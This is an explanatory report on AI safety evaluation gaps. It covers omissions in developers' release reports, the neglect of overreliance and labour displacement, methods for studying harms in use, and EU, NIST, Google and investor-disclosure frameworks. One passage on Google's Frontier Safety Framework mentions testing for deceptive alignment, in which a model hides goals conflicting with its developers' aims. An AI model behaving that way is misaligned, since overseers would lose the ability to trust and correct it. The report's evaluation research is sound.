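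Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The table shows how many of the release reports omitted each category and how many third-party results the researchers found, counting each model in a source separately.

| Category | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
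| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

The two averages make developers' tests look less detailed than they are. A developer's report scored 0 for every category it left out, while a third-party study counted only in the categories it addressed. When release reports did cover a category, their average score works out to about 1.7, so roughly half of the gap between the averages comes from omissions and the rest from less detailed explanations. Reuel and colleagues also scored only the amount of detail, so a company could get a 3 for a fully documented test that measures the wrong thing.

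Third parties can't fill every gap. Anyone with access to a model can test it for toxic language, but only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what pay. This probably explains why the researchers found no third-party results on labour. Outsiders can also lack the information they need to assess energy use. One interviewee said some cloud providers won't reveal even a data centre's zip code, which an evaluator would need to estimate the emissions from its electricity.

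Developers' reports on environmental costs and bias have become less detailed. The average environmental score was 1.7 for the 17 models from 2022 and 0.2 for the 47 from the first nine months of 2025. The bias score fell from 0.9 to 0.6 over the same period, though it recovered to 1.1 in the third quarter of 2025. Part of the decline could come from new developers who never reported much, but some established companies also cut back. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

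Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit developers in September 2025 to find out why. One said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and developers played it down because of the political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Toxic content gets more attention because companies already treat it as a threat to their reputation. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the fall in environmental reporting supports the interviewees' account. Developers had reported these figures before, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why they stopped.

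### Why the study leaves out societal harms

Reuel and colleagues did not score any of Solaiman and colleagues' five societal categories. They wanted to compare what developers can control and often assess before anyone builds a product on the model. Societal harms depend on the application, which the developer of a base model often knows little about, and laws for particular fields may already require separate tests. The study therefore contains no score for overreliance or labour displacement. Its labour category covers people who label data and moderate content, not people who lose work to the finished system.

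These are good reasons to limit a study, but weaker reasons for a developer to ignore the subject. A company that only licenses a model to a bank may know little about the bank's customers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run their own chatbots, so they choose the interface and can study how people use it.

Google DeepMind (2023) proposed that model developers take the most responsibility for testing capabilities, companies that build applications for studying human interaction, and third parties for assessing effects on society. The drawback is that third parties would be assessing the broadest harms with the least access to data. Universities, for example, can study employment records, but they can't tell which firms have automated whole jobs with a model unless someone shares that information.

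Companies that build applications don't necessarily publish what model developers leave out, either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed AI agents and found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but customers can't use unpublished results to compare agents.

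### What has changed since 2023

Safety tests have long neglected societal harms. In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of. Three-quarters of these tested text, four tested audio and none tested video. Most looked at a model's outputs in isolation, and few examined how people used a system or how it affected society.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to mid-December 2023 and found more than 200 evaluations with the same gaps. They also showed how a narrow test can become the standard measure of a broader harm. Researchers built two sets of sentences, Winogender and WinoBias, to study how software decides whom a pronoun refers to. Because the sentences show whether a model links occupations with men or women, developers began using them as general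 tests of social bias, and other researchers copied the idea for image generators. Of the survey's 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, 23% measured links between gender and occupation. A model could do well on all of those tests and still stereotype people by religion or disability.

Rauh and colleagues considered some quick ways to extend existing tests, such as transcribing a generated recording and running the transcript through a test for toxic text. But the transcript leaves out the tone of voice, and it wouldn't reveal that the recording imitates a real person's voice.

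Researchers have done much more work on systems in use since the 2023 survey, including randomised trials of AI tutors and payroll studies of young workers. Much of this evidence comes from outside the companies, and it appeared after millions of people had started using the systems. The survey's criticism of tests that ignore context is therefore less true of research as a whole now, but it still applies to the information buyers have on the day a model comes out.

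*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* argues that existing tests can't fully capture harms that develop as someone uses a system over time. It cites a count in which about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved data from human participants. Many of the other papers didn't need participants, so the figure doesn't directly measure neglect. It does suggest that AI researchers didn't routinely study people when developers were settling on their standard tests.

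### Methods for studying harms in use

Rauh and colleagues think evaluators can borrow most of the methods they need from fields such as economics, psychology and ethnography. Each method shows a different part of how an output leads to harm.

#### Field tests

In a field test, evaluators observe people using a system where they would normally use it, and ideally compare them with similar people who don't have it. The clinic trial of the PreA chatbot worked this way.

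Field tests are more realistic than laboratory experiments, but they make overreliance harder to measure. Evaluators can plant wrong answers in a laboratory, but they should not plant a wrong diagnosis in a real patient's file, so they have to wait for the system to make mistakes and then ask experts to find them. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and each doctor sees 100 assessments, a trial needs 50 doctors to collect about 100 mistakes. To measure labour displacement, evaluators would have to assign the system to some workplaces and not others, and follow hiring for long enough to see a difference.

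#### Usage logs

A company can also analyse past conversations with its system. Anthropic did this before the 2026 midterms and found requests for voting advice, which made up only about 0.01% of American conversations. A survey of a thousand people could easily miss a use that rare.

Conversation logs don't record what happens after the user closes the window. If someone asked for a drug dose and got a wrong answer, the logs don't show whether the person took the drug. If a company used Claude to write its advertisements, they don't show whether a copywriter lost the contract. Outsiders also depend on the AI company to choose what to study and publish the results, because it can't freely share private conversations.

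The Maryland tutor trial avoided some of these problems by combining students' requests with their final grades. The logs alone would have shown many requests for explanations and solutions, which could reflect either diligence or dependence. With the grades, the researchers could at least see that access to the tutor had not helped.

#### Long-run surveys

To detect a gradual change, researchers need answers to the same questions from before and after people adopted a system. Fairlie and Wu could compare graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 with earlier summers because the US government's monthly household survey began before ChatGPT existed. A company that starts asking questions on the day it releases a product lacks some of the earlier answers needed for such a comparison.

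Only a large survey can show much about a particular occupation. In the YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, 3% said they had lost a job to AI, or about 38 people. Spread across ten occupations, they would average about four in each, too few to show whether translators were doing worse than programmers.

#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring means collecting complaints, news reports and other signs of harm while people are using a system. Outsiders already do some of this. The AI Incident Database (2026) publishes round-ups of new incidents, and the one for May to July 2026 groups them by kind of harm. One group has 12 entries on sexual images and abuse, and another has 19 on false or unreliable material in places such as court filings, policy documents and journalism.

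Monitoring can catch uses that nobody thought to test. But if it relies on reports of separate events, it will miss slow harms, as incident databases do. A company that wants to know whether its users are becoming dependent has to check deliberately, for example by asking the same users about it every few months.

### What European rules ask developers to assess

Companies sometimes study these harms voluntarily, but the interviewees' remarks suggest that a legal duty would have more effect. The table shows whether three official or company frameworks cover overreliance and labour displacement.

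| Framework | Overreliance | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice: risks that developers must always assess | Not named; harmful manipulation is the closest | Not named |
| EU code of practice: serious incidents | Only if it leads to a listed harm, such as a death | Not listed |
| US generative AI profile (2024) | Named | Mentioned, but without a category |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as applied in 2025 | Not among the areas tested | Not among the areas tested |

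The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet the duties on safety and security. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may choose another way, but the Act's rules are binding, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026.

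Developers who sign the code promise to assess "systemic risks". CSET, the Georgetown research centre, lists four that they must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, and developers have to write scenarios of how each risk they identify could arise in the real world. A developer could therefore list overreliance on AI medical advice as a risk to public health, or mass unemployment as a risk to society.

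The legal definition makes this less likely. A systemic risk has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Many societal harms in the taxonomies can occur without such abilities. A publisher can replace an illustrator with a cheap image generator, and people followed wrong answers from chatbots much weaker than today's. A developer could reasonably argue that such harms are serious but not specific to its newest model.

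Manipulation also differs from overreliance. Manipulation concerns a system's influence on what people believe or do, while overreliance can begin with a mistake in a neutral answer. Even if a developer trained a model never to flatter or pressure anyone, users could still copy its errors into court filings.

The choice of four risks was controversial. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes tension during the negotiations over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal attention to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. It finds that the four mostly reflect traditional AI safety concerns and cover fundamental rights only to a limited extent, mainly under manipulation. There is a practical case for a short list, since developers can test a model's hacking skills before release and withhold the model if those skills are too dangerous, but they can't observe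 a fall in illustrators' income until after release. However, the five broader types of risk already include harms that are hard to test, so the code's drafters could have named some of these without requiring the same kind of evidence.

Outside researchers have begun to measure models against the code. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) calculates a "systemic risk index" from tests of models. The researchers compared two language models' ratings with those of two people on 96 items. This comparison can show whether the automated ratings are reasonable, but evaluators would still have to study a model's users to learn whether it manipulates anyone in practice.

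### Which harms count as serious incidents

The AI Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, and the code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
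| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must also report an incident when it only suspects that its model was involved, if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final version within 60 days of doing so. The final version must include the chain of events, the victims, and the inputs and outputs that contributed.

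Suppose a patient dies after taking a dose that a chatbot got wrong. The company would have ten days to report the death, and its account of the chain of events should show that the patient trusted the answer. If the patient noticed the mistake and threw the pills away, the case would not be a serious incident, although the company should track patterns in such near misses. The report would therefore record overreliance as a cause of harm, much as Li and colleagues coded it as improper use.

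Lost commissions don't fit any row, whether they affect one illustrator or a thousand, because the code lists serious harm to property but not to income. A dismissal could be reportable if it broke a law protecting fundamental rights, for example if the employer used AI to select workers for dismissal by ethnicity, but it would be reportable because of the discrimination, not the job loss.

Sexual images made without consent are more likely to qualify, because the list includes serious harm to mental health. But the developer may have trouble finding out about them, especially if another company's app produced the images. The code therefore asks developers to make reporting easier for users and for companies that build on their models. Developers also promise to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. If many similar incidents occur within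 a reporting period, the developer may combine them in one report, so regulators would need the number of victims as well as the number of reports.

Slow harms are harder to fit into incident reports. A company has to give the start and end dates of an incident, though approximate ones will do. Nobody can date when a teenager became dependent on a companion chatbot, and the company might first hear of it after a suicide attempt. The code also defines post-market monitoring as lasting until a company withdraws a model from the market. Some users' grief begins then, as the complaints about GPT-4o showed, so a company could monitor a model for that whole period and miss the harm caused by withdrawing it.

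The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. This matters when a hospital or employer uses a product built on a model, because the product's provider may learn of an injury long before the model's developer does.

### An American profile and a company framework

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use generative AI. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a more detailed guide for developers, refers readers to the NIST profile as one of several taxonomies of risk.

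The NIST profile lists 12 risks. One of them, "human-AI configuration", includes overreliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it, so the profile covers these harms more explicitly than the EU code's list of four risks. The profile mentions effects on labour markets as an example of a risk that extends beyond any single organisation, but none of its 12 categories is about jobs. That omission makes some sense in a guide for individual organisations, since an employer can't measure what happens to a whole occupation, though it can count the jobs it cuts and the vacancies it stops filling.

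Companies use their own frameworks to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework for dangerous abilities in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers' aims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the framework's "critical capability level" in any area, but it had improved so much at cyber tasks that Google planned to test more often and speed up safeguards.

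The four areas include neither overreliance nor labour displacement, although Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed both in their taxonomies. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's approach to evaluation and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework both acknowledge that harm depends on social conditions. However, none of the tests that trigger a response under Google's 2025 framework reflects that dependence.

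Labour displacement would be hard to add to such a framework in the same form. A capability level works for cyberattacks because a particular skill may make an attack possible. Displacement doesn't begin at any obvious skill level, and customers usually want a model that does tasks well. Overreliance is easier to include. Before release, a company could show volunteers a fixed set of right and wrong answers, measure the share of wrong ones they accept, and delay the release or change the interface if that share is higher than for the previous model. This would catch a new design that made users less careful, though it wouldn't predict how many people would be harmed.

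### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also have to tell investors about important risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, but many made only general statements or gave little detail about what they were doing to reduce the risk.

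Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether company filings mention harms that have already happened. They took incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 American companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents |
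|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit or investigation only | 3 |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 194 of the 278 cases it covered only the technology, such as a chatbot, or only the type of harm, such as misinformation. In the other 84 it covered both. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in a filing, either directly or through a lawsuit.

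The count of four is fairly reliable. The researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents without using search terms and found nothing they had missed. The lawsuit category is less reliable because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications. Even if all three count, companies disclosed only seven of the 307 incidents.

The sample isn't representative of AI harms in general. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the incidents, and the researchers excluded private companies. Many of the incidents involve systems that aren't generative, such as driver assistance and content recommendation. Companies may also have discussed incidents on their websites or in calls with investors, which the researchers didn't search.

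Chincholikar and Chawla do not conclude that any company broke the law. Companies generally have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an event can badly hurt somebody without affecting a large company's profits. The largest sums in the disclosed cases were losses to the companies themselves. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs related to Cruise, its self-driving car company.

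Investor filings are a poor substitute for incident reports, even though the same event may belong in both. If a chatbot's wrong answer injures one patient, the injury is unlikely to appear in a filing unless it leads to a significant lawsuit, an investigation or a large cost. Labour displacement may even look like good news to investors, because it reduces the wage costs in a company's accounts.
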